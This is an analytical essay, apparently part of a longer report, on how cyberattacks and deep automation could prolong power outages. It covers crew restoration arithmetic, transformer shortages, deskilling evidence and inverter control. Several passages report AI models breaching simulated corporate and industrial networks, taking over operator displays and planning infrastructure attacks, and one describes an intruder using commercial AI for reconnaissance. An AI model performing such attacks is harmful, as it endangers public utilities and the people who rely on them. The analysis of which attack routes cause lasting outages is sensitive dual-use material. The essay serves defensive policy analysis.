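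Suspected tampering can slow restoration even when nothing is damaged, because crews should check the suspect relays before closing a breaker. In the earlier crew model, ten crews needed 30 hours to visit 300 sites for an hour each. If checking the relays adds an hour to each visit, they need 60 hours.

Replacing a large transformer takes far longer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in a survey in the second quarter of 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Other estimates are higher:

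- IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) gives waits of up to four years, and says that the average has almost doubled since 2021.
- NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by a US government advisory council, mentions an American factory with a five-year wait. In 2020 buyers had waited only months.
- MRO's *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, from a regional grid reliability body in North America, puts the wait for large substation transformers at more than five years in 2024.

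The shortage continued in May 2026, when pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Patrick Tarver, a broker, told Power Magazine that there was no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings. He has an interest in saying so, and the magazine found his claim difficult to check. Even on his figures, a replacement takes more than a year. Because of the shortage, an attacker who destroyed a transformer today could do more lasting harm than one who did so in 2020, even without any improvement in hacking.

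A utility can often restore power before a new transformer arrives by using another line, installing a spare or borrowing one. MRO recommends that utilities join programmes for sharing spares and keep larger stocks. It also points out a gap in the mandatory American planning standard, which requires utilities to assess equipment with lead times of more than a year but does not require them to have a firm solution. A shared stock that can cover occasional failures may run out if an attacker destroys many transformers at once.

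A small group of customers can account for a large loss if the utility cannot reconnect them. Suppose an attack cuts off 225,000 customers, and the utility reroutes power to all but 5% of them. If the other 11,250 waited 128 weeks, they would lose about 242 million customer-hours, more than all 225,000 would lose in a 30-day outage. The utility would almost certainly find them a temporary supply well before then, perhaps from mobile generators, but it would have to pay for that supply until the replacement transformer arrived.

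Physical damage is also poorly suited to coercion. An attacker who has destroyed a transformer cannot offer to reverse the damage, as they could with a locked controller, and can only threaten to destroy more equipment.

Attackers can also cause lasting losses without breaking heavy equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions a recent case in France in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires. Staff can restart a refrigerator by hand, but they have to throw away the spoiled food. The loss was far smaller than that from a regional blackout, but manual fallback could limit it only if staff noticed in time.

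### Striking more sites than there are crews

The number of sites alone would extend restoration from hours to weeks only at a very large scale. Ten crews making one-hour visits would need 30 days to cover 7,200 sites. Flat batteries are a more realistic problem. In the earlier example, ten crews reached 80 of 300 substations before the batteries ran down at the other 220. If each remaining substation then needs a four-hour visit because the crew has to bring and connect a generator, the whole job takes 96 hours, just past the 89-hour threshold in the bargaining example.

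The attackers in Kyiv apparently aimed for something like this scale. SecurityWeek reports that they tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems at Ukrenergo but compromised fewer than they intended. Shared weaknesses, such as the Polish mobile network and the similar setups at American water utilities, could help an attacker reach hundreds of systems.

A state that wants to hit many utilities on one day would probably have to break in well beforehand and stay hidden. According to an article carried by Harvard's Belfer Center, the US Department of Homeland Security reported in 2018 that Russian military intelligence had infiltrated the control rooms of power plants across the United States over the previous year. Intelligence officials told the article's reporters that hackers were putting far more effort into planting malware in the grid than into political targets. The article says the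 access could in theory let Russia take control of parts of the grid.

Attackers who gain access to many control rooms still have work to do before they can cause a blackout that exhausts the crews. In 2015 the attackers needed months to learn the systems of just three companies. The malware from 2016 reduced some of that work. E-ISAC found that parts of it could map a control network automatically, and that its developers had built it in modules so they could adapt it to other targets. E-ISAC thought the most important implication was that attackers would need less time to cause an effect after entering a SCADA system. But it also judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their patience in learning the target's systems. That learning is harder to transfer from one utility to the next than the malware is.

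A wide attack may also leave utilities with fewer crews to borrow. If every utility in a region suspects it will be attacked next, each has a reason to keep its own crews.

### Attacking again after each repair

How much a repeated attack achieves depends on how soon the attacker can strike again:

share of time without power = length of each outage ÷ (length of each outage + time until the next one)

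If each outage lasts six hours and each new attack takes six months to prepare, customers are without power about 0.14% of the time. If the attacker can strike again 18 hours after every repair, the share rises to 25%.

The attackers behind the 2016 malware may have planned a second strike. E-ISAC reports that the malware contained two activation dates, 17 and 20 December, but only the first matches the known outage. The later date may have been a backup in case the first attempt failed.

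The attackers in Poland had a better opportunity because they were still inside the smaller plant's network when staff began reloading the controllers. Their last recorded action there before covering their tracks was to open the SCADA system's web page, most likely to see what they had achieved. They then wrecked the controller they had entered through. This hid their methods, since CERT Polska could recover no useful logs from it, but it also closed their own way back in. An attacker who wants to return has to leave a way in, which investigators may find.

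As long as operators can run the equipment by hand, they can simply leave it under local control after the first attack so that it ignores remote commands. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had AI models attack a mock factory. A local setting on a motor stopped one of the models from starting it remotely. A persistent attacker can therefore force operators to keep extra staff on for a long time much more easily than it can cause a long series of blackouts.

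### Falsifying the readings

Manual restoration depends on accurate information. If a dispatcher's screen wrongly shows a healthy voltage, she may send crews somewhere else. False readings could also lead staff to shut down a plant that is running normally or energise a line that is not ready. Even without an attacker, missing information probably caused one of the failed start-ups in Chile.

In the Booz Allen test, a model took over the operators' screens and found that one SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. From that gateway, it could have sent commands to the controllers while showing the operators something else. A US warning in July 2026 about Iranian-affiliated attackers showed that this method is also used outside laboratories.

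Falsified readings work best before anyone suspects them, because staff can then check the equipment directly. But once staff find one false reading, they may have to check every instrument the attacker could have reached.

False readings could add days to a recovery if operators had to check equipment site by site, and a wrong switching decision could cause physical damage that takes much longer to repair. None of the blackouts in Ukraine is known to have lasted longer because crews acted on false readings. Operators who have practised restoring a grid by telephone and paper map would be harder to mislead, since they already rely on readings that people take on site.

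### What capable AI changes

Published tests of AI hacking have mostly measured whether a model can break into a system. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the attack would take people 20 hours. The model failed in a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

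AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so, and the corporate simulation in six. Both networks were small and undefended, and lacked the security tools common in real companies. The model started with access to them and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no newer result on an industrial simulation.

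On 1 December AISI published a harder test on a simulated corporate network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run. The newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If 300 utilities had networks equally easy to enter, breaking into all of them would cost about $50,000. Real utilities may be harder to enter, because the simulated company had no security staff to respond and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift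 in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. His advice to companies included making sure they could isolate and recover their systems while keeping critical services running.

The Booz Allen test came closest to a real plant. Its laboratory had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, and the models met all eight of the firm's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. People had to approve each exploit and each physical action, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer could, but they did in one run what had previously taken several specialists days.

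The models also corrected their mistakes. One changed the wrong version of the operators' display, found that this had no effect, and then found the right one. The partly automated tools in Poland did not recover from failures this way. If attackers use models that do, utilities may lose some of the protection they have had from attackers' mistakes.

Models are less reliable when nobody fills the gaps in their plans. Frenos, a security company, tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated industrial systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, Yeni Şafak reports, but the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, reached only 36.2%. This gap may not last long, since AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the general hacking ability of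 closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Dragos reported in May 2026 on a real attack in which an intruder in several Mexican government networks used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to identify a water-sector management page as a possible route to operational technology. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems.

All of this reduces the effort needed to gain access, which matters most for attacks on many sites and for repeated attacks. In the formula for repeated attacks, cutting the preparation from six months to two days would raise the share of time without power from 0.14% to about 11%, if every attack succeeded. But these tests did not measure how long a crew would take to restore service. Moving a robotic arm is also much easier than destroying a transformer, which may have several layers of protection that an attacker cannot reach over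 a network. Even a model that enters a utility in 16 minutes cannot remotely open or close a breaker that a technician has switched to local control.

### Which routes could last for weeks

Of the five routes, only physical damage could by itself leave some customers of a well-staffed grid without power for weeks. Aurora showed that such damage is possible on one machine, but nobody is known to have caused it on a public grid through an intrusion. Destroying control equipment and backups could stop an individual plant for weeks if the plant cannot run without that equipment. The attack on the smaller Polish plant came fairly close to causing such a stoppage, but good backups prevented it.

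Attacking many sites is more likely to add days than weeks to an outage, unless the attacker also damages equipment or the utility has very few crews. Attackers have reached dozens of sites at once, but those attacks did not leave customers without power for days. Repeated attacks and false readings could keep staff working by hand for weeks, but customers probably wouldn't lose service for that long without a mistake or a gap in staffing. These estimates assume that a technician who reaches the equipment can still take control of it there.

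## How automation can remove the means of manual operation

Crews who reach a substation can restore power by hand only if the equipment still has controls that work without the network, and if they know what to do with them. Premise 2 holds that deep automation takes this ability away, as SANS warned in January 2016. It could happen in five ways, and money reverses some of them more easily than others:

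| What the utility loses | How quickly | Whether money can buy it back |
|---|---|---|
| Local switches and gauges | In one refurbishment | Yes, but not during a blackout |
| Field staff close to the equipment | Over years | Yes, after years of hiring and training |
| Skills and site knowledge | Some skills within months; site knowledge when people leave | Skills, through practice; site knowledge only partly |
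| Processes slow enough for people to control | Over years, as generators change | Not with staff, but with other automatic equipment |
| A number of sites that crews can visit | Over years, as customers install devices | Not with crews |

### Local switches and gauges

Ukraine's substations still had Soviet-era manual controls in 2015, according to E&E News, an American energy news service. In an older substation, copper wires connect a switch on a panel to the breaker, and the measuring instruments to a row of gauges. A digital substation sends measurements and commands as data over optical fibre, and a screen can replace the whole panel. If the network fails or an intruder tampers with it, the crew may lose both the screen and remote control.

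A digital substation can still have manual controls, and many breakers have one in their own cabinet. Operators can rely on that control during an attack only if it bypasses every computer an intruder could lock, and the same is true of manual controls for pumps at a waterworks.

Michael Assante of SANS and two other specialists wrote in 2015 that hundreds of digital devices had come to support each major piece of grid equipment. They wanted utilities to put more people and nonprogrammable backup controls on the most vital parts of the grid, E&E News reported. Their figure measures how much software the grid contains, but it is weak evidence about manual control, because a substation with hundreds of digital devices may still have all its original switches.

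Losing gauges may hamper restoration more than losing switches, because dispatchers without SCADA rely on crews to read the gauges. A crew that can close a breaker but can't tell whether the line is live has to bring its own instruments or wait. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that operators used to computer displays may have major problems if the displays disappear in an emergency. She thought it sensible, if ironic, to wire the main readings directly to their own displays and leave only the detail to software.

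Switches and gauges are ordinary products, so a utility that has removed them can buy them again. Most of the cost of reinstalling them is probably in the engineering work and in taking each substation out of service. The utility has to do this work before a blackout, because nobody can rewire hundreds of substations during one.

### Fewer crews and longer drives

Remote control lets a utility run a substation with nobody there. One of Assante's co-authors recalled that a generation ago, utilities relied on workers who slept at the substation and changed settings when told to. Today a crew usually has to drive there to operate it by hand. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is harder to maintain for a company spread across several states than for one whose staff are all in one small region.

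The effects of fewer crews and longer drives multiply. In the earlier crew model, ten crews spent 40 minutes driving and 20 minutes switching on each visit, and finished 300 sites in 30 hours. If the utility halves the number of crews and each drive takes twice as long because the crews cover larger areas, the same job takes 100 hours. Customers would get their power back gradually, so the average wait would rise from about 15 hours to about 51. The new average is still below the 89-hour threshold in the bargaining example, but the increase requires no damage to equipment.

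It is less clear that automation has made the crews smaller. The United States has more than 100,000 electrical lineworkers, according to EEI (2026), an association of investor-owned utilities, but a single count does not show whether that number has fallen. However, 59% of utility employers reported difficulty hiring lineworkers in 2024, according to a national employment survey cited by EnergyNow (2026).

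A 2023 survey by the Center for Energy Workforce Development, an industry body, was more reassuring. It covered 41 utilities that together had more than half of all American utility jobs. According to the American Public Power Association, the center concluded that younger workers had largely filled the gap the industry once expected retirements to leave. In 2022, total departures and hiring both reached their highest levels since the survey began.

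A small utility can be in serious trouble that a national average doesn't show. CETWAC (2025), a workforce committee in Washington State, quotes a survey respondent who said that 44 of the 55 staff at one public utility district were due to retire within two years. The respondent had asked other districts and put their average expected loss at around 40%. These are one person's figures, and only about 7% of the employers in the survey, which also covered the building trades, called replacing retirees their biggest problem. But at least 40% of the employees of one Kansas cooperative have retired since 2017, according to NRECA's *Survey Energy Sector Job Turnover Remains High Amid Skills Shortage*.

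None of these surveys separates the effect of automation from the effects of retirement, rising demand for electricity or competition for electricians. A utility may automate because it cannot find staff, and automation could then make the shortage permanent. POWER, a trade magazine, reports that AI systems which predict equipment failures reduce the need for large maintenance crews. If the utility therefore doesn't replace people who leave, it will have fewer people to send out after an attack, even though the remaining crews can handle the ordinary work.

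Utilities can pay to rebuild a field force, but new lineworkers need years of training, and rural districts may struggle to house them. Utilities will also be competing for the engineers who plan restorations. IEEE PES (2025), a professional society, estimates that the world will need between 450,000 and 1.5 million more power engineers by 2030.

### Why unused skills fade

"The electric power industry could be run manually," Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, said at a conference after the Ukrainian attack. "We used to do it." Bainbridge had explained three decades earlier why past experience with manual operation might not be enough to return to it.

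Her paper is mainly about process plants. A designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Without practice, the operator first loses the finer points of timing and how large an adjustment to make. A former expert may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target. Something has usually already gone wrong with the plant when the operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than on an ordinary day.

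The operator also has to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time. A classroom course can't fully replace experience, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

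Bainbridge was most worried about the next generation of operators. The people who supervised automatic plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand before, but later operators could not be expected to have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She drew on other people's experiments but did not measure how much skill operators had lost.

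### Tests of airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they ever practised without the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot what control inputs to make.

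The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skills. During the approach to the runway, for example, they held their assigned course, speed and altitude about as well without automation as with it. They did worse when they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. They could still tune the radios, but several lost track of which step came next. Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing, and only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error.

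The researchers then made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed from their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was working. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until they set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who said they practised such failures in training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones.

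Casner and colleagues had no test results from before the pilots used automation, so they could not measure a decline directly. Some of the pilots may always have been poor at diagnosing faults. Two other findings make skill loss more plausible. Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the flight made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

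### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Colonoscopy allows a more direct comparison. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using such software in late 2021. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

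Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something other than lost skill might explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully correct for, and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation and trends over time to the possible explanations.

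With the software switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, according to Healthcare in Europe, lower than the doctors had managed before they had any software. This is odd because an earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raised detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors' own detection had fallen so far that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

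Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Among the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding one were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This interval is consistent with a small loss of skill but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted odds fell by 31%. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies counted different growths and used different software.

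*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a single centre that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients examined between 2021 and 2023, adenoma detection did not decline over time in the rooms without the software. The Polish result may be right for the clinics and months it covered, but it is weak evidence that the same will happen wherever people work with AI.

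### From cockpits and clinics to substations

Closing a breaker is more like steering an aircraft than diagnosing its instruments. Crews also operate breakers by hand for maintenance, so they probably keep that skill even at a highly automated utility. The skills the pilots lacked resemble those needed for other parts of a restoration, such as remembering which lines are live, working out the next step and noticing that a reading must be wrong. Dispatchers who have always had complete data on their screens may find it harder to work around missing signals like those in Chile.

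Switching crews have some protection that the pilots did not. They usually follow written steps and repeat each one to a dispatcher, whereas the copilot in the simulator was told not to offer advice. They can also often stop and check when working on a dead line, which pilots cannot do in flight. But the pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, while many crews have never restored a dead grid. The skill studies therefore probably apply better to dispatchers, and to staff running a water or heating plant by hand, than to a technician closing one breaker.

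Site knowledge, such as which switch sticks or which gate floods, is lost when the person who has it leaves. The 2023 workforce survey found that more than 60% of lineworkers and engineers had less than ten years' service, so many of them joined after their employers had installed remote control. They may still be able to work by hand, but fewer of them will have learned the job without automation, as Bainbridge's supervisors had.

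A utility can pay for staff to practice manual operation, and skills they once learned well should return fairly quickly. It can also ask experienced staff to write down what they know before they retire. Once they have gone, their successors may have to rediscover some of it during an emergency.

### Processes too fast for people

If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. How fast it falls at first depends on how much energy is stored in their spinning parts:

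fall in frequency per second = share of supply lost × normal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

The inertia constant is roughly the number of seconds for which that stored energy could supply the whole grid. If a 50-hertz grid with a constant of 5 seconds suddenly loses a tenth of its supply, its frequency starts to fall by 0.5 hertz per second. Without any response, it would be 1 hertz too low after two seconds. With a constant of 2 seconds, it would fall that far in 0.8 seconds, which is too little time for a dispatcher to make a telephone call.

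Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Inverters have no heavy rotating parts, so a grid that relies on them tends to have less inertia, but a battery can change its output within a fraction of a second when its software commands it. This makes the grid more dependent on software without removing any manual ability, because sudden changes in frequency were always corrected by automatic governors on the generators and never by hand.

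Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

The change matters most after a blackout, when one generator on each electrical island normally holds the frequency steady. On an island with only solar panels and batteries, an inverter has to set the frequency. If its software is unusable, staff can still decide when to connect each block of customers, but they cannot set the frequency themselves, and hiring more people would not help. A utility could instead keep some conventional generators or a spare inverter with a simple fixed program. Either would give the owner the kind of recourse that premise 3 rules out.

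### Too many small devices to visit

A utility that once depended on a few power stations may now also depend on batteries, solar panels and car chargers in thousands of homes. If someone disrupts 50,000 of these devices and each needs a one-hour visit, ten crews working around the clock would need nearly seven months to reach them all. To finish within a day, the utility would need 2,084 crews. No plausible budget would cover that many, so the utility can't realistically fall back on visiting every device.

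The utility may not have to send crews to every device. Opening the breaker on a feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, disconnects every device on it at once. If the 50,000 devices are spread over 100 feeders, the ten crews could reach all the breakers in ten hours, although everyone on those feeders would lose power too. Owners could also switch off their own devices, if the utility can contact them and enough of them agree.

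Many devices need no site visit when they lose their connection, because they fall back to safe local behaviour. A home battery might keep charging and discharging on its last settings, just as the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after the distributors lost contact with them. But harmful settings sent over a working connection do not trigger this fallback. Protection then depends on whether the device has limits that a remote command cannot change.

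### How automation helps crews

When a tree falls on a line, automatic switches can find the damaged section, disconnect it and reconnect the sections on either side through other lines. Suppose a feeder supplies 3,000 customers in six equal sections, and the repair takes three hours. If a crew needs an hour to find the fault and switch the other five sections back by hand, the outage totals 4,000 customer-hours. If automatic switches do the same work in a minute, the total is about 1,540. The crew also has less to do and can move on to the next fault sooner.

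These savings happen every year, whereas a serious cyberattack may never happen. Suppose a utility's 225,000 customers each lose two hours a year in ordinary outages, and automation saves 30% of that, or 135,000 customer-hours. Suppose automation would also lengthen the outage from a cyberattack from six hours to 48 for all of them, adding 9.45 million customer-hours. It would take 70 years of savings to offset that increase. If such attacks happen less than once every 70 years, automation reduces the total time customers spend without power.

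An attacker who wants leverage cares more about the bad case than the average. The utility in this example serves its customers better in most years but is easier to threaten, although 48 hours is also below the 89-hour threshold.

Several people in the industry thought the 2016 enthusiasm for manual backups went too far. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that pursuing them at the expense of better cyberdefence was "a step backward", and that companies should apply better patches and write secure code. Eric Spiegel, who headed Siemens USA, said a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts, though he admitted it gives attackers more ways in. Siemens sells such equipment, but Assante, who favoured returning to simpler controls in vital places, also said automation was "driving incredible benefits".

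Storms also help maintain some manual skills. After a hurricane, crews drive out, look for damage, switch lines by hand and work long shifts, often alongside crews from elsewhere. But a storm gives them no practice at working with a control system they cannot trust. Because automatic switching works well, it may also reduce the practice crews get from smaller faults.

Good records can make up for some of the lost site knowledge. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited Ukraine's recovery to people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". An accurate digital map of every breaker can give a newcomer part of that knowledge if the crew has a copy that works offline. POWER reports that utilities also use augmented reality to let senior technicians guide less experienced colleagues remotely. California Insider cites a claim by the consultancy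 Deloitte that AI assistants trained on manuals and incident logs can help technicians fix more faults on the first visit. In a blackout, the guidance may fail along with the communications unless it is stored on the technician's device.

### What AI adds to conventional automation

Most of these losses do not require AI. Remote control allowed utilities to close staffed substations, and a fixed program can run a pump or a battery. Bainbridge was writing about the control systems of the early 1980s, and the pilots' flight computer followed a programmed route. Of the skill studies, only those on colonoscopy involve AI.

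AI could extend the loss to judgement. A conventional system opens a breaker when a measurement crosses a limit, but people still diagnose unusual faults and decide the order of repairs. If AI systems take over that work, staff will get less practice at the kind of thinking in which the pilots did worst. Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a decision, the person supervising the computer has no sound way to tell a good decision from a bad one.

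Limiting AI to advice may not prevent people from losing skills. The colonoscopy software only marked the screen, and the doctors still did the examination themselves. If the Polish result is right, people can lose a skill while remaining fully in charge of the task, though the Norwegian result suggests that this loss is not inevitable.

None of these surveys and experiments measured how quickly one utility could restore power by hand before and after it automated. Premise 2 therefore relies on engineering reasoning and on comparisons with other jobs. A direct test would time the same exercise, with SCADA switched off, before automation and a few years after. It would also need a similar utility that had not automated, because changes in staff or weather could otherwise distort the result, as a change in patients may have in Poland.

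## What granted authority adds to intrusion

According to Premise 4, granted authority matters more than intrusion. The loss of manual fallback helps a hacker who breaks in as much as a supplier with permission, so it can't be the reason.

### Four cases with 60 sites

Suppose someone opens the breakers at all 60 of an electricity distributor's substations and disables remote control. If the company has kept its manual fallback, it sends out 12 crews that need an hour per site, and they finish in 5 hours. If it has lost that fallback, only 2 crews are still qualified. They need 4 hours per site because they have to bring instruments and work out what state the equipment is in, so they finish in 120 hours.

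| Who opened the breakers | Manual fallback kept | Manual fallback lost |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder | 5 hours | 120 hours |
| A supplier with granted authority | 5 hours | 120 hours |

The rows are identical because crews find the same breakers open whether the command came from an intruder or from someone with granted authority. Losing manual fallback makes the outage 24 times as long, but authority does not change its length as long as both parties can reach the same sites.

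The 120 hours exceed the 89-hour threshold in the earlier bargaining example, but only the last customers wait that long. If power returns to each area as a crew finishes there, the average wait is 62 hours, compared with 3 hours with 12 crews. Under the earlier assumptions, the company could still refuse a demand, but it would lose far more by refusing than before.

Granted authority starts to matter if it gives the supplier a wider reach than the intruder. Suppose the intruder gets into only 20 of the 60 substations. With manual fallback, the outage lasts 2 hours after the intrusion and 5 hours after the supplier's commands. Without it, the outages last 40 and 120 hours. The supplier's wider reach therefore adds 3 hours with manual fallback and 80 hours without it. Losing manual fallback greatly enlarges any advantage that granted authority already has over intrusion, but does not create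 one.

### Recourse other than manual work

Premise 3, that whoever controls the automation can then cause a lasting loss, holds only if the owner has no other way to recover. But staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant recovered by reloading its control programs. If each of the 60 substations kept a simple fixed program that an ordinary technician could start in an hour, the company could use all 12 crews again and finish in 5 hours.

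CISA and ASD's ACSC, in their guidance on AI in operational technology, advise owners to set performance limits below which a plant returns to non-AI control, and to explain in their incident plans how staff would bypass or replace an AI system. They also suggest that contracts let the operator switch off AI features, and that buyers ask whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

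The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't show how many owners have such a reserve. A reserve program is useless if the supplier can overwrite it through its update connection. But an owner that keeps a separate copy, and people who can load it, is much less exposed than premise 3 assumes. The premise holds only for owners that have lost both manual operation and any independent automation.

### What AI and automatic controllers do now

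Most of the AI uses that the agencies describe give advice:

| Use | What the system does | Advice or control |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Estimates from past data when equipment will need work | Advice |
| Fault detection | Looks for early signs of trouble in SCADA data and alerts operators | Advice |
| Decision support | Recommends actions to operators | Advice |
| Small models inside local controllers | Detect anomalies, balance loads and help keep a process in a safe state | Can be closed-loop control |
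| Language models and AI agents in business networks | Improve workflows, sometimes using data exported from the plant | No direct control of equipment |

The list mixes established uses with potential ones and names no plants, so it is weak evidence of how common each use is. It does suggest that language models have little authority over equipment, since the agencies place them mainly in offices and write that they almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The models closest to the equipment are small ones that makers train in advance for a narrow task.

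An owner may also acquire AI without deciding to grant it any authority. The agencies report that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and that it may need an internet connection to work. They expect devices that can help engineer and modify a plant's controls. A utility that replaces an old controller with the current model could then give the manufacturer more influence.

Closed-loop control of a grid doesn't require machine learning. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes an automatic controller that the French transmission operator RTE uses to fit more renewable power into its 63- and 90-kilovolt networks. Each controller covers an area of about ten substations and acts within seconds. It uses model predictive control, in which a computer predicts the effects of possible actions, carries out the best next step, and repeats the process with new measurements.

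RTE's design limits this authority. The control centre plans ahead and sets the targets that the zone controllers follow, while protections at each substation act within milliseconds as a last resort. If a similar controller failed in the 60-site example and disabled its ten substations, the company would need an hour to restore them with 12 crews, or 20 hours with 2. Splitting control into zones can therefore offset much of the effect of losing crews.

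The zones offer less protection against someone who controls the layer above them. False targets from the control centre could affect every zone at once, unless the zone controllers reject unsafe targets. RTE also holds this authority over its own grid, so although the case shows that a large operator trusts software to act in a closed loop, it is not an example of an operator handing that power to an outside supplier.

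### Solar inverters within one manufacturer's reach

Solar manufacturers have a much wider reach than any single zone controller. Their inverters usually connect to the internet, and the manufacturers use that connection for maintenance and software updates. The consultancy DNV studied the resulting risk to the grid for the industry association SolarPower Europe in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025).

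From 2015 to 2023, Huawei shipped inverters with a combined capacity of 114 gigawatts to Europe, and Sungrow shipped 54, out of about 350 from all makers. Nobody publishes how much of this capacity each maker can still control, so DNV assumed 70%. On that assumption, Huawei could control about 80 gigawatts and Sungrow about 38. SolarPower Europe says seven makers could each control more than 10 gigawatts, although its published shipment figures give only six.

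Advocates sometimes drop DNV's 70% assumption. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents European makers, writes in *Restrict remote access of PV inverters from high risk vendors* that Huawei and Sungrow "control remote access to 168 GW". That figure counts everything the two companies shipped. Applying DNV's 70% would reduce it to about 118 GW, which is still far above the level at which DNV expects serious trouble.

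DNV used two thresholds, the roughly 3 gigawatts that the European grid keeps in reserve to cover sudden losses and a loss of 10 gigawatts, which it estimated would most likely start a chain of further failures. It called for more research on the second figure. In 2023 the grid lost 2.66 gigawatts when two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same time, but the frequency dropped only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which utilities automatically cut off customers.

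A malicious command could do more than switch inverters off, because inverters also affect the grid's voltage. DNV was concerned that a large number of them could make the voltage swing so quickly that protective devices disconnect other generators. The details of DNV's simulations are confidential, so outsiders can't check how likely this is. The German broadcaster DW reports that nobody is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

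Even a successful attack of this kind might cause only a short blackout. The lines, breakers and conventional power stations would probably still work, and crews could start restoring the grid without the affected inverters. Spain and Portugal took 12 to 16 hours to recover from their 2025 blackout. The country might then be short of power on sunny days until somebody repaired the inverters, but it would lose little at night, when solar inverters produce nothing. The extent of the manufacturer's control over inverters therefore largely determines how many people lose power, but the length of the blackout depends on how quickly crews can restore the grid.

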